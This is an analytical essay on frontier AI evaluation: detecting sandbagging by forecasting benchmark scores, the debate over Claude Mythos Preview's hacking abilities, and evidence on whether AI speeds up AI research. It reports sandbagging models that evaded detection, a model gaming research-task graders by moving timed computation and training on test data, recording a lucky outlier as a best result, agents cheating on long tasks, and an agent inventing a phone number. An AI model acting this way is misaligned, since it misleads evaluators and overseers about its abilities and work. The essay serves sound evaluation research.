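Suppose forecast errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and 5% of models sandbag. The evidence for sandbagging is strongest if sandbagging would lower the score by exactly the observed shortfall, d. A model that sandbags is then exp(d² / 2s²) times as likely to produce that shortfall as one that doesn't. The odds start at 19 to 1 against sandbagging, so the shortfall must be about 2.4s to make the odds even.

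| Basis of the forecast | Typical error, s | Shortfall for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and Elo (Pimpale and colleagues) | 9.5 points | 23 points |
| Score on another benchmark (Amin) | 8.2 points | 20 points |
| Smaller models with the same training recipe | about 3.8 points | 9 points |

The last row converts an average error of 3 points into a standard deviation. Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking in the auditing game, underperformed by 13 points. A shortfall that large raises the probability of sandbagging from 5% to at most 16% with Amin's error, but could raise it to 95% with the developer's smaller error. It could therefore be much stronger evidence for a developer than for an outsider.

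Even that figure is too high, because the calculation leaves out every other cause of a low score. The simple scaffold alone lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 29 points, so testers should check the set-up before they suspect the model. They should also expect false alarms if they check many benchmarks. With 20 independent benchmarks, an honest model has a 40% chance of scoring below at least one 95% interval.

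The data used for a forecast also affects whether it can reveal sandbagging. If a model sandbags on every benchmark, a forecast of one score from the others will look right. The sandbagging models that imitated weaker models and evaded detection in the study by Taylor and colleagues could pass this check, but a forecast from compute might expose them. A model that sandbags on only one subject should stand out more clearly against its scores on related subjects.

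A score above the forecast may mean that test questions leaked into the training data, or that progress sped up. For mathematics, there is evidence from outside the benchmarks. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, and that it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected this kind of result in about 2054. These problems had no known answers that could have leaked, so the jump in mathematical ability was real, regardless of the exact FrontierMath score.

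Forecasts that are too low also make sandbagging harder to notice. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best Cybench score at the end of 2025 would be 66%, but it was 82%. A model that could score 82% but deliberately scored 66% would have matched their forecast.

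## Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview seemed to have jumped well above the trend in hacking skill, but people using different tests disagreed about whether it had. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 but did not release it for general use, because it thought attackers could do too much harm with it. It gave access to selected companies and open-source projects so that they could fix their software first. This program, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

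The claimed leap covers two skills. Discovery means finding a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that an attacker could use. Exploit development means writing code that uses the flaw. An attack requires both, while a company that wants to repair its software mostly needs discovery.

### Anthropic's own figures

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a test in which models tried to write exploits for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had since fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

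In another test, Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale, where the highest level means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and none at the highest. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a little over twice as many, and reached the highest level ten times. Even in Anthropic's own figures, exploit development improved much more than discovery.

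Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview mostly saturated their older benchmarks, so they had it search real software for flaws that nobody had reported. The model can't have memorized such flaws, so leaked answers can't explain its results. But nobody knows how many flaws it missed, or how many an older model would have found for the same money. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

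### Simulated networks and a cyber index

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model separately. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of them, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not complete the other range, Cooling Tower. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show that the model could break into a well-defended network.

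In May, an independent analysis called *How good is Mythos?* compared public cyber scores with the trend of earlier models and found almost no leap. Its pooled estimate put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of the trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. Even the optimistic estimate for Mythos Preview was 2.6 months. The analysis also noted that Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the 32 steps of the cyber range The Last Ones in its best attempt, so completing all 32 was a smaller advance than it sounded.

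A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a very different figure. Epoch AI used a version of the method behind its general index to combine about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a Cyber-ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

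### Why the estimates differed

Some of the testers had used a different version of the model. Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved during its development, from the stronger one that Glasswing participants received in April. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for a newer checkpoint than the one in AISI's first report. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, though, two equally good models that succeed about half the time would differ by at least this much on The Last Ones in roughly a quarter of comparisons.

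Saturation also hid part of the gap. *How good is Mythos?* treats CyberGym as the strongest evidence against a large jump. In this benchmark, models try to crash programs through known flaws, and Mythos Preview scored 83.1% to GPT-5.5's 81.8%. The significance of that 1.3-point difference depends on the highest achievable score. On the S-shaped curve that such analyses use, it represents a small step in ability if the ceiling is 100%, and a step six times as large if the ceiling is 85%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague to identify the flaw, and it suspects that the real ceiling is lower still.

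The benchmarks also measured different skills. One of the on-trend scores came from a Microsoft benchmark in which models write rules for detecting attacks, rather than finding vulnerabilities or developing exploits. *How good is Mythos?* pooled its benchmarks by taking the median, so one or two harder tests could not have moved the estimate much. A median has the same weakness here as a majority vote among elicitation methods, because the tests that can't detect an ability may outnumber the ones that can.

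Two benchmarks released after the announcement left more room for higher scores. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on both. ExploitGym has 898 known flaws in widely used software, and ExploitBench has 41 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In both, the model has to turn a flaw into an exploit that runs code of the model's choice.

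| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: crash a program through a known flaw | 83.1% | GPT-5.5: 81.8% |
| The Last Ones: attack a simulated network | 6 of 10 (newer checkpoint) | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| ExploitGym: full exploit within two hours | 157 of 898 | Opus 4.6: 15 of 898 |
| ExploitBench: full exploit | 21 of 41 | All other models in the same scaffold: 0 of 41 |

Mythos Preview's lead grows as the task gets closer to a complete exploit. The ExploitGym comparison with Opus 4.6 somewhat overstates this lead because Opus 4.6 was two months older, so GPT-5.5 is the fairer comparison. On ExploitBench, one other model produced full exploits for 2 of the 41 flaws, but only in its own proprietary scaffold.

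These results are fairly good evidence, because Anthropic made its claim first and the new tests could have contradicted it. Academic researchers led both benchmarks. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but ExploitBench's developers checked the results and transcripts. The Cyber-ECI adds less to AISI's results than it seems to, because it includes AISI's exercises and ranges.

The seven-month figure is much less certain than the existence of a lead. The two models' intervals overlap, and the estimate depends on the date assigned to each model. *How good is Mythos?* notes that the other models in its trend are dated by their public release, while Mythos Preview has to be dated by its announcement. If Mythos Preview were dated by a later public release, its lead would shrink by a month for each month between the two dates.

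### Counting vulnerabilities

Epoch AI found no public benchmark that still separated the best models at discovering vulnerabilities, so it counted publicly recorded vulnerabilities rated high or critical across 21 organizations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The rise in flaw counts coincides with both the release of Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws. OpenAI was also paying for a similar program, called Daybreak. If organizations had spent several times as much on searching with older models, the counts might have risen just as steeply. Epoch AI doesn't know how much anyone spent, so it can't calculate how many flaws were found per dollar.

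Such counts also depend on the stage at which they are made. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and collected 23,019 candidate flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. The table shows the counts as of May 22, from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*.

| Stage | Number |
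|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed in that review | 1,726 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Fixed | 97 |
| Published as security advisories | 88 |

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had a patch and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The objection about details is fair, but the small number of patches is weaker grounds for doubt, since maintainers had acknowledged most of the reports and patching takes time. Anthropic also follows the industry custom of waiting 90 days before it publishes a flaw, so any count of published flaws lags by months. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, relayed the same figures to open-source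 maintainers the day after Anthropic posted them.

Outside reviewers confirmed 90.8% of the flaws they checked, but that rate may not hold for the 21,119 they did not check. Carlini and colleagues explain that Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the reviewed flaws are not a random sample.

### Reports from Glasswing partners

Mozilla's scans of Firefox come closest to comparing two models on the same code. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that a scan with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs, and that Mythos Preview then found 271. The older model went first and presumably found some of the easier bugs, which makes the difference more impressive. But Mozilla did not put equal effort into the two searches, and a longer search with Opus 4.6 might have found many of the 271.

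Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 bugs, compared with the 5 to 10 it normally finds in a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. The company used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the figure can't be credited to Mythos Preview alone. About 30% of the reported bugs were false alarms, although the rate fell after the company gave the models more information about its systems.

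Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding vulnerabilities is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. The evidence is mixed. Carlini and colleagues report that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, and Cloudflare was also pleased with the accuracy of the model's reports. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, praised how well the model read source code but found that it was less good at validating exploits and sometimes overstated what a finding meant in practice. None of these partners published false-alarm rates for an older model on the same code. Epoch AI also points out that they had received free credits from Anthropic.

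### One flaw in curl

The best-known evidence against a leap in vulnerability discovery comes from curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, never got direct access to the model, but someone else ran a scan of 178,000 lines of code for him, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, writes that his team rejected three as false alarms, classed one as an ordinary bug and accepted one, of low severity. (Epoch AI counts all four rejected findings as false alarms.) Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg called the hype "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than those tools.

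He also cautioned that the earlier tools in his comparison had searched code that still contained easy bugs, and that each round of fixes makes the next bug harder to find. Epoch AI goes further, suggesting that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found.

Still, Stenberg said at the time that more bugs remained, and the next release of curl, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) describes them as the result of a community effort after the Mythos scan. Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* quotes a count by AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws. AISLE credits itself with six of the 18, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with one each.

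So the scan apparently missed most of what other people found within weeks. But it was a single scan, whereas many researchers worked on curl over that period, and Anthropic had needed a thousand runs to get its results on OpenBSD. The low yield is therefore weak evidence of what the model could find with more scans. In October, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced another 22, one of which is only the third since 2021 that the project has rated high severity. He did not say which tools were used to find them.

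### Older and smaller models on the same flaws

If cheap models can find the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities, the case for a leap in finding flaws is much weaker. Fort tested this for AISLE in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave eight small or inexpensive models the function that contained each flaw, along with some context, and asked whether the code was safe. All eight detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

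However, Fort had already picked out the relevant code for the models. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which also sells tools for finding flaws, gave five models the whole file and ran each of them eight times. None reliably found either flaw. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs, but when Semgrep showed it only the relevant function, it identified at least two of the flaw's three components every time.

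Vidoc Security got a third result when it had GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 review code in chunks. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 failed in all three. Both models reproduced the FreeBSD flaw every time but only partly worked out two others. Opus 4.6 went from never finding the OpenBSD flaw to always finding it, depending on how the testers divided up the code. Older models already had much of this ability but needed the right set-up to show it.

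All three groups knew which flaws to look for, but someone doing a real search also has to rule out an enormous amount of sound code. At a reader's suggestion, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, and they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. If one function in 100 has a flaw, and a model flags every flawed function and two thirds of the sound ones, its warning raises the probability of a flaw from 1% to only about 1.5%. This is close to a worst case, because ordinary code is probably easier to recognize as sound than a function that someone has just repaired. Fort responds that the software around the model should filter out the false alarms.

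### What a fixed budget would show

The dispute over exploit development is largely settled in favor of a real jump in ability. But nobody has yet shown how many more flaws Mythos Preview finds than an older model for the same money. The price matters because *How good is Mythos?* puts GPT-5.5's cost per token at a quarter to a fifth of Mythos Preview's. Suppose an expensive model finds a certain flaw in 50% of its runs, and a model at a tenth of the price finds it in 10%. For the cost of one run of the expensive model, the cheap model can run ten times, which gives it a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of finding the flaw. Those ten runs also produce ten sets of false alarms to check.

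A useful test would give each model the same budget and the same hours of expert review, on code whose flaws experts know but have not published. Each model would need a scaffold that suits it, and the reviewers should not know which model wrote which report. Repeating the test at several budgets would be worthwhile, because the cheaper model might do better only at some of them.

Testers without a list of known flaws could still estimate the total number from the overlap between two models' findings. If one model finds 40 flaws and the other 30, with 20 in common, and they search independently, the code contains about 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 flaws. But both models will tend to find the same easy flaws, so their searches wouldn't be fully independent and the estimate would be too low.

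Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) is the closest thing so far to a common test of finding vulnerabilities. In August, Semgrep ran Mythos on four codebases with 144 known flaws of one type, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. Mythos found 20 of them (13.9%), which placed it 15th of 17. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, and GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, found 16.0% for $4.29 a run. Of the flaws Mythos reported, 80% were real, the fifth-best rate.

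This is a poor result, but it is hard to apply to the original claim, because Anthropic's evidence came mainly from a different type of flaw, errors in how programs handle memory. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many types of flaw at once, while the other models had a prompt for this one type. Semgrep also used an AI judge to score Mythos and fixed rules to score the rest, and it had no cost figure for Mythos. Changing only the scaffold changed the share of flaws that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found by a factor of 6.5, which is larger than any gap between models in the test.

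Anthropic's later results suggest steady progress in discovery. On a private benchmark where models must find flaws in open-source programs and crash them, Opus 4.8 succeeded 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7%, and its successor, Mythos 5, 80%. Epoch AI considers this perhaps the closest thing to an unsaturated discovery benchmark, though it also tests some exploitation.

Other developers are also catching up. In a later test, AISI found that a leading open-weight model matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges, which put it four to seven months behind the best models. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

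## How far AI speeds up AI research

In April 2026 Anthropic also had to judge whether Mythos Preview could speed up AI development. Such a model could start a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps produce the next one sooner. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold to catch such a loop early. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

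Nobody can directly observe whether AI has doubled the rate of progress, because that would require knowing how much progress people would have made without it. Anthropic therefore had to rely on indirect evidence.

### Anthropic's evidence

Earlier system cards used a set of automated research tasks. The table's last column gives the score that Anthropic considers equivalent to a certain amount of expert work.

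| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Equivalent to expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel (low-level chip code) | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Speed up language model training | 34× | 52× | 4× (4 to 8 hours) |
| Train a four-legged robot (score) | 20.96 | 30.87 | 12 (4 hours) |
| Write a compiler (complex tests passed) | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% (40 hours) |

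A model that failed these tasks could hardly do much AI research, so failures used to be informative. Passing is much less informative, because research also involves deciding what to work on, and recent models pass nearly all the tasks. Anthropic no longer uses the scores in its judgement. The scores are also a poor measure of how much the model improved. Opus 4.6 reached 427× on the kernel task in an experimental scaffold, better than Mythos Preview's result in the standard one. Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen on these tasks before. It moved computation out of the part of a program that the test timed, and it trained a forecasting model on the grader's test data. Anthropic excluded those runs.

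Anthropic then asked 18 employees about the model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. In a separate poll, technical staff estimated their productivity relative to working without AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times.

Anthropic also built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted one straight line to its leading models' scores up to a breakpoint and another from there on, then divided the second slope by the first. Three breakpoints gave ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, so scores had begun to rise faster. The highest ratio comes from putting the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, which leaves the second line with only two models, two months apart.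 If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, that ratio would have been about half as large. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to score Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is which benchmarks to include. Lewis's objection that such an index has no meaningful intervals applies here, since a ratio of slopes requires them.

Outside testers gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement those four. The model had little time for experiments, so the result is a lower bound. But the problem was well defined and easy to check, so it suited AI better than most research does.

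Anthropic gave the most weight to its staff's experience with the model, rather than to any of these results. Staff had used the model extensively, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgement, and Anthropic illustrated it with failures from daily work. In one, a user asked whether Anthropic's own interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident, contradictory answers before the user told it to run a test, which took one request. In another, the model reran identical code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. Anthropic considers such failures representative, but it picked the examples from reports of problems, so they don't show how often the model fails.

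### Why Anthropic did not credit AI for the faster progress

The faster rise in scores could have meant that AI was already accelerating AI research. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that it had not doubled the pace:

- The people behind the gains said in interviews that they had made their advances without significant help from the AI models of the time.
- The trend looks backward. Earlier models were available while Anthropic built Mythos Preview, so any acceleration from AI would be their doing.
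- Higher productivity does not turn one-for-one into faster progress, because experiments also need compute. Anthropic estimates that the effect on overall progress is below 2×, and that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one staff reported.
- In the first weeks of use, staff credited the model with several major research contributions. Each turned out to be smaller than they had thought, or different in kind.

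Anthropic calls these reasons independent, but only the interviews are direct evidence about what caused the bend. The productivity poll and the early claims are about what Mythos Preview does for its users. Applying them to the bend requires inferring that if Mythos Preview doesn't double the pace of research, weaker models probably didn't either. That inference is reasonable, but both reasons depend on it.

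The trend reflects past progress, but this is not evidence about what caused that progress, since it would be equally true if AI had done most of the work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the argument even supports the opposite conclusion, because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce a larger one. So if the interviews turned out to be misleading, this argument would be a cause for concern rather than further reassurance.

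The other three reasons share a source of error, because each depends on Anthropic's employees judging how much of the work the AI did. If researchers tend to underrate the AI's part, the interviews, the poll and the follow-up of early claims will all understate it. The productivity argument also uses one separate estimate, of how strongly progress depends on researchers' output, but Anthropic has not published it. It has not published the details behind the interviews either, though it gave outside reviewers more information.

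The follow-up of early claims has another weakness, which Anthropic partly concedes. Because it checked claims that the model had made a large contribution, it could show that a contribution was smaller than claimed but couldn't find one that nobody had noticed.

### METR's review of the previous risk report

METR had found similar problems in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By then most of the automated tests were saturated, so the report depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, argues that this survey provided little evidence about the risk.

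The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. The survey's title and wording also made it clear to employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model crossed a threshold, and referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

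Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct this. METR saw no sign that anyone pressured the five. Still, a company that rechecks only the worrying answers corrects only the mistakes that make a model look more capable than it is. The physicists Henrion and Fischhoff studied may have gone wrong in the same way, by looking harder for errors when a result surprised them. Anthropic skipped the follow-up conversations for Mythos Preview but said it suspected they would have lowered the numbers.

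METR also thinks the survey's question about replacing an entry-level researcher is a poor guide to how much AI could speed up research. If AI carried out all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction of research, progress might speed up enormously without anyone being replaced.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research.

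The absence of public reports is stronger evidence when a real case would probably have become public. Suppose the initial probability that a model can automate research is 10%. If there was a 90% chance that this ability would have become public, the absence of reports lowers the probability to about 1%. If the chance was only 30%, the probability falls to about 7%. Opus 4.6 was on general release, so its situation is closer to the first case. Mythos Preview was available only inside Anthropic and to selected partners, so the argument that supported the February report is much weaker for this later model.

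METR's review wasn't fully independent either. Anthropic supplied some of the evidence privately and had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

### What "four times as productive" could mean

Anthropic cited a fourfold gain in productivity from AI but did not explain what it meant by productivity. Redwood Research says it would greatly shorten its forecasts if the fourfold figure were true. Redwood Research would define the gain as how much faster all employees would have to work, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, to make up for losing AI. Its low-confidence guess for that figure is about 1.55×.

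It then converts this speed-up, L, into overall progress. It assumes that research progress grows as L^a × C^(1 − a), where C is the compute available for experiments, and that research accounts for two thirds of AI progress. The remaining third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. With C held fixed,

overall progress = (2/3) × L^a + 1/3.

Redwood Research's best guess for a is 0.55, and it considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The last row of the table uses 0.25, which roughly reproduces Anthropic's claim that a doubling would require about ten times the reported gain.

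| Value of a | Overall progress if L = 4 | L needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1× | 3.7× |
| 0.55 | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.25 | 1.3× | 39× |

If staff really worked four times as fast, whether Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold would depend on a, and at 0.7 the model would have crossed it. Anthropic's unpublished estimate seems to be just outside the range Redwood Research considers plausible, on the reassuring side.

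But the poll probably measured something else. METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift, the gain in productivity from AI. Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours making four changes to a program. If AI halves the time each change takes, the engineer makes eight changes a day and still writes four documents.

The old day's work took eight hours without AI and takes six with it, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%. When AI makes one kind of task five times as fast, METR's three figures are further apart, at 67% for the old day's work, 124% for value and 200% for the new day's work.

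The largest of the three is also the easiest to report, because people think about the work they do now. Some of that work consists of what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. For example, someone might spend an hour building an elaborate data display that would once have taken a week, even though they would have been fine without it. METR's ordering can fail in practice because it assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their tasks accordingly.

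METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. They reported a median speed-up of 3×, but a gain in the value of their work of only 1.4× to 2×, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They knew about METR's earlier research on this kind of misjudgement, which may have made their estimates more realistic or led them to overcorrect. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be unrepresentative. According to METR, Anthropic's fourfold figure came from a Slack poll with 130 responses.

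### Working backwards from the amount of code

Another way to estimate the gain is to start from what researchers produce instead of what they believe. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as before 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, calculated what this implies. In his simplest model, a researcher's output rises by

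U = M^β,

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8.

Kwa shows that the answer hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time to other work, so AI must have made coding much more than eight times as fast to produce eight times the code, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code, but the extra code is worth more. At M = 8 the two effects nearly cancel, and U stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions.

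The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa sets at roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. The gain is 1.9× at β = 0.3 and 4.3× at β = 0.7. The gain exceeds 2× only if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding.

The eightfold figure may also overstate useful output. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase is 4.4×. With that increase, a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code gives a gain of 1.84× to 2.08×. Kwa's central estimate, which counts only AI's help with code, is about 2.5×. Under Redwood Research's formula, a 2.5× gain would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast.

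This method doesn't ask people how much AI helps them, so it is a useful check on the surveys. But it assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, and Kwa notes that they may write more code simply because it has become fun.

### Trials with experienced developers

A randomized trial can avoid both problems. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects, and allowed AI on a random selection of the tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), though the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

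The slowdown applied to the tools of the time and is now out of date. Even then, METR (2025) considered it less robust than the finding that people are bad at estimating their own speed-up. That finding is a good reason to distrust later self-reports, although developers may estimate their speed-up better now that they have more experience with AI.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

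METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

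Leaving out a few tasks can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on nine tasks out of ten, and 80% on the tenth, which the developer never submits. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the true saving is about 12%, three times the measured 4%. Outside analysis gives some support to this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on the tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

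Surveys probably overstate the gain and this trial probably understates it, so the true gain should lie between their estimates, as with the two studies of bowel cancer. That range is wide, from almost no speedup to threefold or more, and it may not apply to Anthropic. The trial's participants were open-source developers using the tools of late 2025, while Anthropic's staff had a stronger model and built much of the software around it.

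### Combining benchmarks, challenges and company information

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The project examined both what the models can do and how they behave, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the evidence on capability. METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and information from the companies about how they use AI agents. It also set eight open-ended challenges, including hacking its systems and working out how to imitate sunlight, and considered public reports of what AI had done in practice and cases where evidence was notably absent.

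METR found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, such as rewriting an existing program or making it faster. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating opponents. This fits the failures that Anthropic described, and the agreement is more valuable because the challenges can reveal weak judgement that an automatically graded benchmark would miss. METR also noticed that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had succeeded only by cheating, so judging these runs by score alone would have mistaken cheating for ability.

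In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for more tests of this open-ended kind. An open-world evaluation gives an agent one long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and experts read the record of what it did. People may step in when something unrelated to the tested ability blocks the agent, such as a form that rejects automated users. Such help would be impractical across hundreds of benchmark tasks.

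In the first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with one avoidable intervention after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on developing the app, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which was visible in the records but would not have been in a pass-or-fail score.

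A single success of this kind sets a lower bound on capability but gives little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests are hard to repeat and can't rank models, because results may differ more between two runs of one agent than between two agents. The tests are better suited to showing that AI can complete some piece of research than to measuring whether research has doubled in speed.

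### Later results from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not continue the faster trend. According to its system card, it scored 1.0 point above the line through the models before Mythos Preview, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. This makes a lasting acceleration look less likely but is weak evidence about Mythos Preview's help with research, because Anthropic announced the two models only nine days apart, and Mythos Preview could have contributed little to a model that was nearly finished.

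Anthropic discussed automated AI research again in its August risk report, which covers events up to July 15. Thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that can request an outside review of the report had not done so. So the company's employees were again judging how much credit their own AI deserved, without the outside check that had exposed the miscounted answer in the February survey.

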